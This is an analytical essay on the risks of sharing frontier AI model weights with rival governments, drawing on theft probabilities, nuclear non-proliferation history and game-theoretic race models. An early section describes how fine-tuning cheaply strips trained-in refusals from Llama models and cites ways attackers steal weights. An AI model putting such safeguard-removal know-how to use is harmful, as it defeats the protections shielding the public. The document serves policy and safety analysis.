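The November rule tightened controls on chips but, according to Holland & Knight, removed a licence requirement for exporting the weights of advanced models. This change may have little immediate effect, because the government never enforced the January 2025 rule that imposed the requirement. The government can also restrict a company's models with a single letter, as Anthropic found in June.

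Weights can't be taken back once somebody else has a copy. Kembery and colleagues warn that once a model can be downloaded publicly, people can share it around the world indefinitely, so a bad decision in one country creates risks in all of them. The developer also can no longer see who is using the model or for what. A government that received weights privately could keep them secret, so the danger would be smaller at first. But whoever provided them would have to rely on that government's security, and might not find out if it failed.

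The recipient can also remove the safeguards. Some, such as filters that block dangerous questions, are programs separate from the model, so the recipient can leave them out. Others are trained into the model, so that it refuses certain requests. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reversed this training in several of Meta's models using one chip and less than $200. The models then refused hardly any harmful requests. Developers have since looked for safeguards that are harder to remove, but nobody has shown that any would withstand a government with skilled engineers and plenty of time.

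So a recipient of Astra's weights would probably get its full hacking abilities, even if the public version refuses to use them. Dennis and colleagues mention sharing systems without the capabilities most relevant to national security, but doubt that this would be easy or the result very useful. Finding flaws in software, for example, takes similar skills to writing good software.

Restricted sharing of weights has already failed at least twice. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of one of the French company's models, as its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed. Neither model was very dangerous, and neither company had protected its weights with military-level security. There seems to be no publicly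 confirmed theft of a current frontier model's weights from a restricted programme, though a careful thief would leave little evidence.

### Nine copies

The risk of theft increases with the number of copies. Suppose thieves have a 3 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from any one holder. With nine holders, the chance that none of them loses the weights in a year is 0.97 to the ninth power, or 76 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is 24 percent.

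| Full copies | Theft within one year | Within three years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 percent | 9 percent | 14 percent |
| Three | 9 percent | 24 percent | 37 percent |
| Nine | 24 percent | 56 percent | 75 percent |

The 3 percent figure is only an illustration, and the calculation treats thefts as independent. If all nine holders used the same software and thieves could get in only through flaws in it, a single flaw might expose every copy at once, but in most years no copy would be stolen. The chance of at least one theft would then be closer to 3 percent than to 24.

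The calculation also assumes that all holders are equally secure, which they won't be. Dennis and colleagues warn that uniform security standards become harder to maintain as more varied parties take part. Suppose eight holders each have a 1 percent yearly risk of theft and a ninth has a 15 percent risk. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 22 percent. Halving the risk at all eight safer holders lowers that chance to only 18 percent, while halving it at the ninth alone lowers it to 15 percent.

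The difference is even larger if thieves can choose their target, because they need only one copy and will prefer the easiest place to get it. Overall security then depends on the weakest holder. If the thieves can make only one serious attempt a year, they will attack the ninth holder, and the risk is 15 percent however much the other eight spend on security.

A project could refuse to give a copy of the weights to anyone who failed a security inspection, but the standard would have to be very high. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues list 38 ways to attack the systems that hold weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and doubt that any company at the time could have withstood attacks by the most capable states. Few of the smaller founders in Forethought's plan would be likely to do better alone, which is one reason the plan divides the encrypted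 weights among them.

If the most capable states can break into any company, China may be able to steal American weights without a bargain, so giving it a copy would add less risk than the table suggests. Sharing would still increase the risk from terrorists and criminals, because those who couldn't steal the weights from an American data centre might find it easier to bribe somebody in a second or third country that had a copy. Sharing also gives the recipient the weights immediately and with certainty, whereas a thief with a 14 percent chance of success over five years may never get them.

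### If open models are only four months behind

All this may overstate the danger, because developers already publish very capable open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that these models were about four months behind the best closed models, and in July the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar gap in hacking skills. If the gap stays that short, giving nine governments the weights of a frontier model would give them its capabilities only about four months before everyone else has them.

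Dennis and colleagues made a milder version of this point in early 2025. They wrote that most of the world could use free models near the frontier, and concluded that some sharing might be redundant. The argument is stronger for China than for most countries, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight. A Chinese company that received an American model would gain a few months of progress, while a small state with no AI industry would still lack the chips and engineers to make much use of it.

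The harm from releasing a model four months early depends partly on how dangerous its capability is. Suppose that once the model is widely available, there is a 3 percent chance each year that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe. Releasing it four months early adds about 1 percentage point of risk. If nobody else would ever have released such a model, ten years of availability would add about 26 points. So when the yearly risk is low, most of the objection to sharing disappears if others would release a similar model four months later anyway. At a yearly risk of 30 percent, those four months would add about 11 points, far too much to dismiss.

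Delaying attackers' access to a model is most valuable when defenders can use the time. Mozilla's chief technology officer said that Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in the latest version of the Firefox browser, according to TechRadar. Attackers who obtained an equally good model on the first day could search for the same flaws while Mozilla was still repairing them. They would find much less to exploit if they had to wait four months and Mozilla had got the update to most users by then. Giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations first was meant to provide this time for repairs.

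Some defenders can't move that quickly. Hospitals and power companies may run old software for years because updating it could interrupt their work. New vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment usually take longer than four months to prepare. In these cases, a four-month delay would mainly postpone the danger, because the defences would be almost as unready as they would be with no delay.

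A four-month lead also matters when AI is advancing very fast. In Gan's model, four months would be more than a fifth of the most dangerous stretch of development if labs race, but about 6 percent under a common rule on computing power. If AI systems began to do most AI research themselves, a party four months ahead might reach abilities that changed the military balance before open models caught up.

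If a leader gave its partners each new model as soon as it was ready, the partners would always have models about four months ahead of any the public could download. They, and anyone who stole from them, would get every new dangerous ability while defenders were still preparing for it.

The gap may not stay at four months. It also measures models' average performance on tests, so open models could be further behind, or closer, on the few skills that matter most for weapons. If Chinese developers keep up partly through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones, better protection of the American models could widen the gap and generous access could narrow it. The open models would then be weaker evidence that the technology would have spread anyway, because they would have depended partly on access to American models.

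Developers can also stop publishing weights. A company that thought its new model belonged at OpenAI's Critical level might decide to keep the weights private, or its government might order it to. The four-month gap could then grow to several years for the most dangerous models. A leader that assumed the gap was still four months might hand over a model that nobody else was going to release.

One cautious policy is to share a model's weights only after open models have matched it on tests of dangerous skills. This would add almost nothing to proliferation, but it would also give a rival very little reason to stop racing, since the rival could already download an equally good model for free.

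## What sharing nuclear technology did to proliferation

Nuclear suppliers faced a similar difficulty, because technology useful enough to persuade other countries to give up the bomb could also help them build one. Since the 1950s, governments have traded reactors, fuel and training for promises not to build nuclear weapons. No other dangerous technology has as long a record of how these bargains turn out.

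A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. An enrichment plant concentrates the rare form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and it makes ordinary reactor fuel if the operators stop early enough. Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs, but a reprocessing plant has to separate it chemically. Most of the equipment for making bomb material therefore also has a civil use.

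### The bargain

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" to the United Nations. The Baruch Plan had failed, and the Soviet Union and Britain had already tested bombs, so the United States could no longer keep the technology to itself. It offered to help other countries use nuclear energy peacefully, supervised by a new international body. That body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was established in 1957. Its inspectors apply safeguards, checking a country's records and stocks of nuclear material for signs that someone has diverted it to weapons.

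The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made this a general trade. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. The IAEA Bulletin (2005) called this "a system of rewards and benefits".

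The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows enrichment and reprocessing for civil purposes, so a member can legally build much of what it needs for a bomb. Article X then lets it leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

### Does nuclear help lead to nuclear weapons?

Political scientists disagree about whether this trade spread nuclear weapons, partly because they count different kinds of help. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) used the widest definition, covering more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying reactors raised the risk.

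The IAEA gives technical help of its own, much of it for things like cancer treatment. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received IAEA help with the fuel cycle, which covers making reactor fuel and dealing with it after use.

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, looked only at "sensitive" assistance: help with designing a bomb, supplies of bomb-grade material, or help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government, he estimated that states without nuclear weapons were 711 percent more likely to acquire them in a given year if they had received such assistance. Among states that already had weapons programmes, those that had received it were 338 percent more likely to do so than those that had not.

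These estimates are very uncertain, because only nine states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000 and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig's standard errors imply that assistance could plausibly have multiplied the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by anywhere from about 2 to 28. Among states with weapons programmes, the range is about 1.1 to 17.

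Most recipients of sensitive help also never built a bomb. Kroenig lists twelve recipients, and four of them got one, the fourth being North Korea, which tested a device in 2006. The other eight are Japan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria and Libya. Egypt is an odd entry, since Kroenig also uses it as an example of a country that failed because nobody would supply it.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) reached a much more reassuring result by looking only at nuclear power. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, compared with 0.20 percent for other countries. The higher figure comes from only about four cases. Once Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the odds were 1.4 times as high for the reactor countries, a difference that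 could easily be due to chance. Having heavy industry raised the odds about sevenfold.

Countries that were already seeking a bomb also succeeded at about the same rate with and without nuclear power. Four of the nine with a power programme got a bomb, as did three of the eight without one. Miller admits that so few cases make any real effect hard to detect.

These findings conflict less than they seem. Kroenig leaves out power reactors, while Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Help with enrichment or reprocessing could be dangerous even if power reactors mostly are not. On that reading, giving a rival a frontier model's weights looks more like sensitive assistance, because the recipient gets the dangerous capability itself, while giving access through an interface is closer to supplying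 a power station that runs on imported fuel.

### Who asks for help, and who gives it

Countries that want a bomb have more reason to ask for nuclear help, so recipients could be more likely than other countries to build one even if the help made no difference. Suppose that 10 of 100 countries want a bomb and half of those 10 will build one with or without help. If 8 of the 10 get help, along with 12 of the other 90, then 4 of the 20 recipients will build a bomb (20 percent), compared with 1 of the 80 other countries (1.25 percent), making recipients 16 times as likely to build one.

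Kroenig tried to address this by matching each recipient with a country that was similar in wealth, rivalries, alliances and other respects but had received no sensitive help. This raised the estimated increase in risk to more than 1,200 percent. But matching can account only for things researchers can measure, and nobody has a good yearly measure of how much a government wants a bomb. His comparison among states with weapons programmes partly avoids this problem, since all of them wanted a bomb, and it gives the smallest effect.

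Suppliers also choose which countries to help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found very little evidence that concern about proliferation determined who received civil nuclear help. Kroenig reports that states usually gave sensitive nuclear help to countries that shared an enemy with them. The Soviet Union sent parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants to China from 1958 to 1960, partly to help China deter an American attack. France gave Israel a reactor, a reprocessing plant and a bomb design.

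So the largest estimates come from cases in which the supplier wanted a stronger partner, or at least didn't mind one. They are weaker evidence about a supplier that asks for restraint in return and checks for compliance. But they do suggest that this kind of help works when the recipient wants to use it, which is the relevant danger if a government accepts AI weights and later changes its mind.

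### India's Canadian reactor

In 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor, later known as CIRUS, at Trombay near Bombay. The United States sold India the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised both countries that it would use what they supplied only for peaceful purposes, but neither agreement provided for inspections.

The CIRUS reactor started up in 1960. It ran on natural uranium, so India could make its own fuel instead of importing enriched uranium. In 1964 India opened a reprocessing plant nearby to separate the plutonium that formed in the reactor's fuel, drawing on methods that the United States had published under Atoms for Peace. On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device made with CIRUS plutonium under the desert at Pokhran.

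India called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promise. The claim was more plausible then than it sounds now, because American and Soviet engineers had seriously studied using nuclear explosions to dig canals and reach oil and gas. Canada had warned in 1971 that it would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India carried out a test, and it cut off its help after the test. But India already had the reactor, and ran it until 2010.

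India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its test shows the weakness of the earlier, looser agreements rather than of Article IV. The statistics also cover the test only partly, because neither Kroenig nor Miller counts research reactors, and the plutonium came from one.

The test led suppliers to tighten their terms. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate export rules. In 1978 the United States began requiring safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those it hadn't supplied. The rest of the group adopted the same rule in 1992, 39 years after Eisenhower's speech.

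### Centrifuge designs from Amsterdam

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco in the early 1970s to enrich uranium for power stations. Its plants use centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin at very high speed to separate the two main forms of uranium. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job at a laboratory in Amsterdam that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner.

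After India's test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered to help build a bomb. That autumn he spent 16 days at the Urenco site in Almelo, translating documents about an advanced German centrifuge into Dutch. A colleague saw secret drawings at his home and reported it. The Dutch authorities began to watch him, and in October 1975 his employer moved him to less sensitive work. In December he went to Pakistan on leave, taking centrifuge designs and details of the companies that made the parts, and he stayed there.

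Pakistan put Khan in charge of an enrichment project the next year, and he bought components from some of the same European suppliers. According to Kroenig, China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium and a bomb design between 1981 and 1986, and Pakistan probably assembled its first weapon in 1990. From 1987 to 2002 Pakistan, with Khan's help, passed sensitive technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

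None of the three Urenco partners used the project to become a nuclear power. Britain already had the bomb, and West Germany and the Netherlands had less reason to want their own because they had American protection and were part of NATO's nuclear sharing. The danger came from an employee with ties to a country outside the consortium, who saw the German design because the partners were working together and needed it translated.

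Bostrom fears similar leaks from a "CERN for AGI". But Khan's theft is only partly evidence against sharing, because a single national laboratory also employs contractors, and the Dutch authorities had a chance to stop him before he left.

### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, the year the Soviet Union agreed to help it build a nuclear power station. The Soviet Union never began construction. By 1985, North Korea had already spent five years secretly building its own reactor at Yongbyon, and it didn't officially tell the IAEA about it until 1992. By then it had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs, according to an IAEA analysis that Miller cites.

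In March 1993, under pressure to accept further inspections, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium work in return for fuel oil and a promise of two modern power reactors. The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that it was leaving the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

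The treaty did not require North Korea to return equipment or give up its plutonium when it left, and no rule could have removed what its engineers knew. But North Korea had gained much of that knowledge outside the treaty. The Soviet Union had trained its scientists and supplied a small research reactor decades earlier, the Yongbyon reactor resembled a British design whose details were public, and Pakistan provided enrichment technology. Membership mainly gave North Korea time, because other governments waited seven years for it to declare its facilities.

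An AI agreement with the same exit rule would be even harder to enforce. A member that had received weights could copy them before announcing its departure, and three months' notice is a long time when open models trail the frontier by only about four months.

### What suppliers got in return

But several other countries could probably have built a bomb and did not. Miller argues that nuclear power made them easier to watch and gave them more to lose. Foreign companies visit power stations and sell them parts, which gives intelligence agencies more chances to notice a hidden weapons programme. He tested this with 60 declassified American assessments of weapons programmes. The agencies underestimated progress in 15 percent of assessments of countries with a power programme, compared with 52 percent for countries without one.

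Assessments of countries with nuclear power weren't much more accurate overall than assessments of other countries, because 48 percent of the former overestimated progress, against 15 percent of the latter. When the aim is to prevent proliferation, overestimating progress is usually less dangerous than underestimating it. But it can lead to needless sanctions or even an attack. A rival that accepted foreign inspectors in its data centres might similarly fear being falsely accused.

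Dependence on suppliers also gave the United States leverage. Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. By the early 1960s its planned reactors relied on American heavy water, and officials had concluded that reactors using American enriched uranium would be cheaper still. Both options came with conditions that made a weapons programme harder.

Taiwan and South Korea started weapons programmes in the 1970s and nuclear power programmes shortly afterwards. At a meeting in 1977, most Taiwanese officials said they had to accept American demands, since nuclear power would soon provide half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. The United States made similar threats to South Korea, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors unless South Korea gave up plans for a reprocessing plant. Both governments ended their weapons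 programmes later in the decade.

It is hard to know how much the fuel mattered, because the United States also threatened to withdraw military protection from Taiwan and South Korea. Miller calls these easy cases because all of the countries were friendly to the United States. China doesn't depend on the United States for protection or electricity. It does want American chips, which may give the United States some leverage, but it is also trying to replace them.

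Suppliers don't always use their leverage. The United States never threatened France with sanctions over its bomb. It imposed them on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but later waived them when other foreign policy goals seemed more important. When the IAEA's board cancelled and suspended some technical aid to Iran, several developing countries complained that the board was using technical aid as a political tool, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*.

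Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller, arguing from a study of Yugoslavia that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. That seems unlikely to apply to a rival with a strong AI industry of its own. But the supplier can also choose what to share. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* (Cleary) describes US agreements under which the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan receive civil nuclear technology but give up making nuclear fuel. Iran's stake in Eurodif similarly gave it a claim on enriched uranium but not the technology to make it.

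These successes depended on controls that suppliers added because they feared nuclear energy would spread the bomb. Miller therefore calls that fear a partly "self-defeating prophecy." His results support sharing with safeguards while recipients continue to depend on suppliers, but give little support for sharing first and adding safeguards later.

### Where AI differs

Khan left the Netherlands with designs, and Pakistan then needed about 15 years, a network of suppliers and Chinese help to turn them into a weapon. Model weights, by contrast, are a finished product that needs only chips to run. Whoever shares them also keeps a copy, which is impossible with plutonium.

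Safeguards are also harder to apply to AI because model weights can be copied. An IAEA inspector can weigh nuclear material and compare the result with the records, and a few missing kilograms would be a warning. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds it there can't tell from that whether someone has a copy elsewhere.

Most nuclear power stations need new fuel every year or two, and Miller counts only twelve countries that make fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, compared with 31 that run nuclear power programmes. A supplier can therefore keep setting conditions on the recipient's behaviour long after the reactor is built. AI model weights keep working without further supplies, so the closest thing to this leverage for whoever shares them is the promise of the next model, which is worth more when progress is fast.

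Chips are the nearest equivalent to fissile material. Inspectors can count them, but they last for years, so a supplier's threat to withhold them works slowly. How much controlling chips helps depends on what the recipient wants to do. If one copy of a model needs 16 chips, a state with 100,000 chips can run 6,250 copies at once. That many might transform an economy or speed up AI research, and the data centres would be hard to hide. A state with 750 chips can run only 46 copies, but those could be enough for a serious hacking campaign, and the machines would fit in an ordinary office building that inspectors had no reason to visit.

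## Whether more capable parties make defection and racing worse

A state that receives chips, model weights or training under an agreement keeps much of that capability if the agreement fails. It can then race from a stronger position, and a leader that expects this may cut back on safety tests to stay ahead. A payout leaves more of the leader's advantage intact, but it may do less to make losing the race bearable for other states.

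### A race in which teams can cut corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) sets out a simple model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, everyone suffers a disaster.

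Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, for a score of 0.3. A weaker team with a capability of 0.7 can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.2, for a score of 0.5. The weaker team's AI then has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

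Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity towards one another and that only the winner's safety matters. Each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, teams tend to differ a lot in skill, so reducing safety is less likely to change who wins. The teams settle on safety levels at which none would gain by changing only its own.

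The table uses their formulas to work out the average chance of a disaster when enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Three teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 4 | Three teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0 percent | 33 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Only its own capability | 56 percent | 63 percent | 5 percent | 3 percent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 percent | 53 percent | 12 percent | 17 percent |

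When teams know everyone's capability, adding a third team raises the average risk because a close contest for first place becomes more likely. But when μ is 4 and no team knows any capability, even its own, cutting corners is so unlikely to change the result that up to eight teams would all choose full safety. At the same μ, if each team knows only its own capability, a third team lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and the winner of a larger contest is less likely to be weak.

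Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing about capabilities can make teams less safe. Teams are always at least as safe when they know nobody's capability, not even their own, as when they know more. Whether they are safer knowing only their own capability or everyone's depends on μ and on enmity, as the table shows.

The effect of an extra team also depends on how capable it is. If the teams know one another's capabilities, a newcomer weaker than the runner-up changes nothing, because the runner-up remains the main threat to the leader. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were presumably too far behind to affect how carefully the leaders worked, but giving one of them a copy of a frontier model could bring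 it close enough to do so.

### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, the value of a rival's success times the chance of success. To win, the runner-up has to make up the lead by cutting its own safety level below s − Δ. Since its own success is worth 1, its expected payoff from overtaking is also below s − Δ.

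The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, and safety can't go above 1, so it chooses the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

This lets us compare payouts with control-sharing. Suppose the leader starts 0.2 ahead of a rival, and enmity is 1.

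| Arrangement | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80 percent |
| Payout | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| Control-sharing that reduces enmity as much as the payout | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75 percent |
| Control-sharing that reduces enmity twice as far | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50 percent |

Sharing control is safer than a payout if it reduces enmity by a larger factor than it reduces the lead. If sharing leaves the leader with half the lead it would have under a payout, it must leave less than half the enmity. If it leaves three quarters of the lead, enmity has to fall below 0.3 in this example. A vote that gave the rival no technical knowledge would leave the lead at 0.2, so it would only have to reduce enmity slightly more than the payout did.

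This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the enmity between the United States and China or knows how far a payment or a vote would reduce it. The condition also applies only when a payout leaves the leader's safety below 1. A payout that cut enmity to 0.2 would raise the leader's safety to 1, and sharing control couldn't improve on that.

### How large a payout would have to be

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a version of the Windfall Clause whose pledges take effect only if all the firms sign. If the firms value the causes that receive the money as much as their own profits, a 60 percent pledge cuts enmity from 1 to 0.4, as in the table.

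If they value the donations only half as much, the same pledge cuts enmity to 0.57, and a leader who is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.35. If they see the donations as worthless, the pledge has no effect on safety, which is another reason to pay the rivals directly.

Bova and colleagues found that firms gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous. They also found that firms rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead, but both results assume that the winner pays.

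Doubt about payment can change which arrangement is safer. Suppose the leader promises to pay 60 percent of its gains to a rival that would otherwise get nothing. If the rival is certain of payment, enmity falls from 1 to 0.4. If it sees only a 20 percent chance of payment, the promise is worth 12 percent of the gains, and enmity falls to 0.88. The leader's safety is then about 0.23, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get from sharing control, if sharing halves its lead and cuts enmity to 0.4. The payout is safer only if the rival sees more than a one-in-three chance of payment. This comparison assumes that the rival trusts the leader to keep sharing control.

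Control-sharing could also remove a competitor. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that merging teams into joint projects would reduce enmity, and that fewer teams would usually mean less risk. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so its safety is 0.2. If the top two merge and the new team is at least as capable as the old leader, its lead over the remaining team is at least 0.5, and its safety rises to at least 0.5 even if enmity stays the same. But if the weaker partner later leaves with what it has learned, the lead could end up smaller than the original 0.2.

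### When catching up makes a rival safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, helping the runner-up catch up never makes the leader more careful unless it also lowers enmity. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, reaches a more complicated result because its two states can wait. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, a less powerful version that it understands better, or nothing. Its knowledge grows randomly over time until it can use the technology without risk.

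A state that is far behind may give up, since it has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners. Two hostile states that are evenly matched may both use the safer version, because each still has a good chance of winning. The most dangerous rival can be one in between, which is too far behind to win carefully but close enough to win by cutting corners. Stafford and colleagues compare this rival to a runner who could still win, but only by cheating.

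Helping such a rival catch up can therefore reduce the risk, provided enmity is high and the rival is already fairly capable. If enmity is moderate or the rival is weak, helping it makes the race more dangerous. Giving model weights to a state with no frontier AI programme could create a new competitor that is willing to gamble. China, whose open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, looks more like the capable and frustrated rival.

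But reducing enmity lowers the risk more reliably than closing the gap, because in this model higher enmity never lowers the risk, while a smaller gap can raise or lower it. Stafford and colleagues also give conditions under which both states wait until the technology is completely safe. Suppose using the better-understood version has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The states then wait if enmity, multiplied by the chance that the laggard's weaker technology ends the race in one attempt, is no more than 0.02. If the laggard's technology has a 20 percent chance of ending the race, enmity has to be 0.1 or lower.

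Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that other countries should help the laggard. They suggest that building trust, or using rewards and penalties to discourage both sides from deploying the technology, may work better. They also find that, with three competitors, two leaders and one laggard are sometimes safer than a three-way tie or a single leader. So sharing technology with one rival but not another could be safer in some cases.

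### Luck, secrecy and more than one dangerous system

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In its model, a "decisiveness" setting, m, determines how much a small lead matters. If m is 6, a state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins about 77 percent of the time. If m is 0, both states have an even chance whatever their scores. As m becomes very large, the result approaches the formula of Armstrong and colleagues.

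More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to win the race. Decisiveness also affects whether states should know how capable their rivals are. The state that is behind may stop competing if both learn that they are far apart, but both may cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

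They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missile production without showing what they had, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rapidly built up its own forces. By 1961, when it learned the estimates were wrong, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

South Africa is cited as a case where secrecy prevented an arms race. It built six nuclear weapons without announcing them, and no rival responded with a programme of its own. This gives little support for hiding AI capabilities, because the same secrecy would let a member of an agreement cheat.

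A joint project would show its members how closely matched they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this would be useful early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed, but could be dangerous near the end if members no longer trusted the agreement. Sharing information is therefore safest when members can't easily leave to race alone.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. This seems realistic for AI, since a model can cause harm during testing even if its maker loses the race. In such races, both states choose less safety because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. Sharing weights and chips could have a similar effect by allowing several parties to train and run dangerous systems of their own.

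### What newer work adds

Several models from 2026 suggest that restraint is harder when there are more competitors or when they hide their capabilities. In one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as described by Gan, splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In another, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to approach a safety threshold that rises over time. The firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

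*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies a harm from racing that the older models leave out. Some safety research can only be done on AI systems that have reached a certain capability. When developers race, they spend less time at each level of capability, so researchers have made less progress on safety by the time more dangerous systems arrive. A large lead helps with this only if the leading developer uses it to slow down.

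In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants also took account of their opponent's earlier choices, and their attitude to risk alone didn't explain their decisions.

This fits the idea that a rival with a realistic chance of catching up may take more risks. It also suggests that visible restraint by one side could encourage restraint by the other. But participants in a simplified game have no military advisers and no country to lose, so the experiment is weak evidence about the size of either effect in a race between governments.

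### Breaking away from a joint project

In all these models, each competitor is a single decision-maker, but the members of a joint project can turn against one another. A member can leave with what its staff have learned, run a secret programme alongside the official one, or, if it hosts the project, take it over.

The wartime atomic bomb project involved all three kinds of betrayal or breakdown, or close to it. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States pooled their work and agreed not to use the bomb against a third country without each other's consent. About two dozen British scientists went to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. But in 1946 the US Congress banned sharing atomic secrets with other countries, and in 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent.

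The United States could end the partnership because the laboratories and factories were on its territory. Britain could do little about it, but its scientists remembered much of what they had learned. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design of the bomb that Britain tested in October 1952. Klaus Fuchs, another member of the British mission, had meanwhile passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the first Soviet bomb by one or two years.

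Britain was a close ally of the United States, so its bomb did not start a race between them. A rival expelled from an AI project might react differently, because it would know more than before and have new evidence that the host couldn't be trusted. The host could then face both the smaller lead that comes from sharing and the high enmity that comes from having no agreement.

Secret programmes can also exist under an agreement that looks successful. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1975 while secretly expanding its own programme. Parts of the work took place in closed cities that didn't appear on most maps. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russia didn't admit that the programme existed until 1992.

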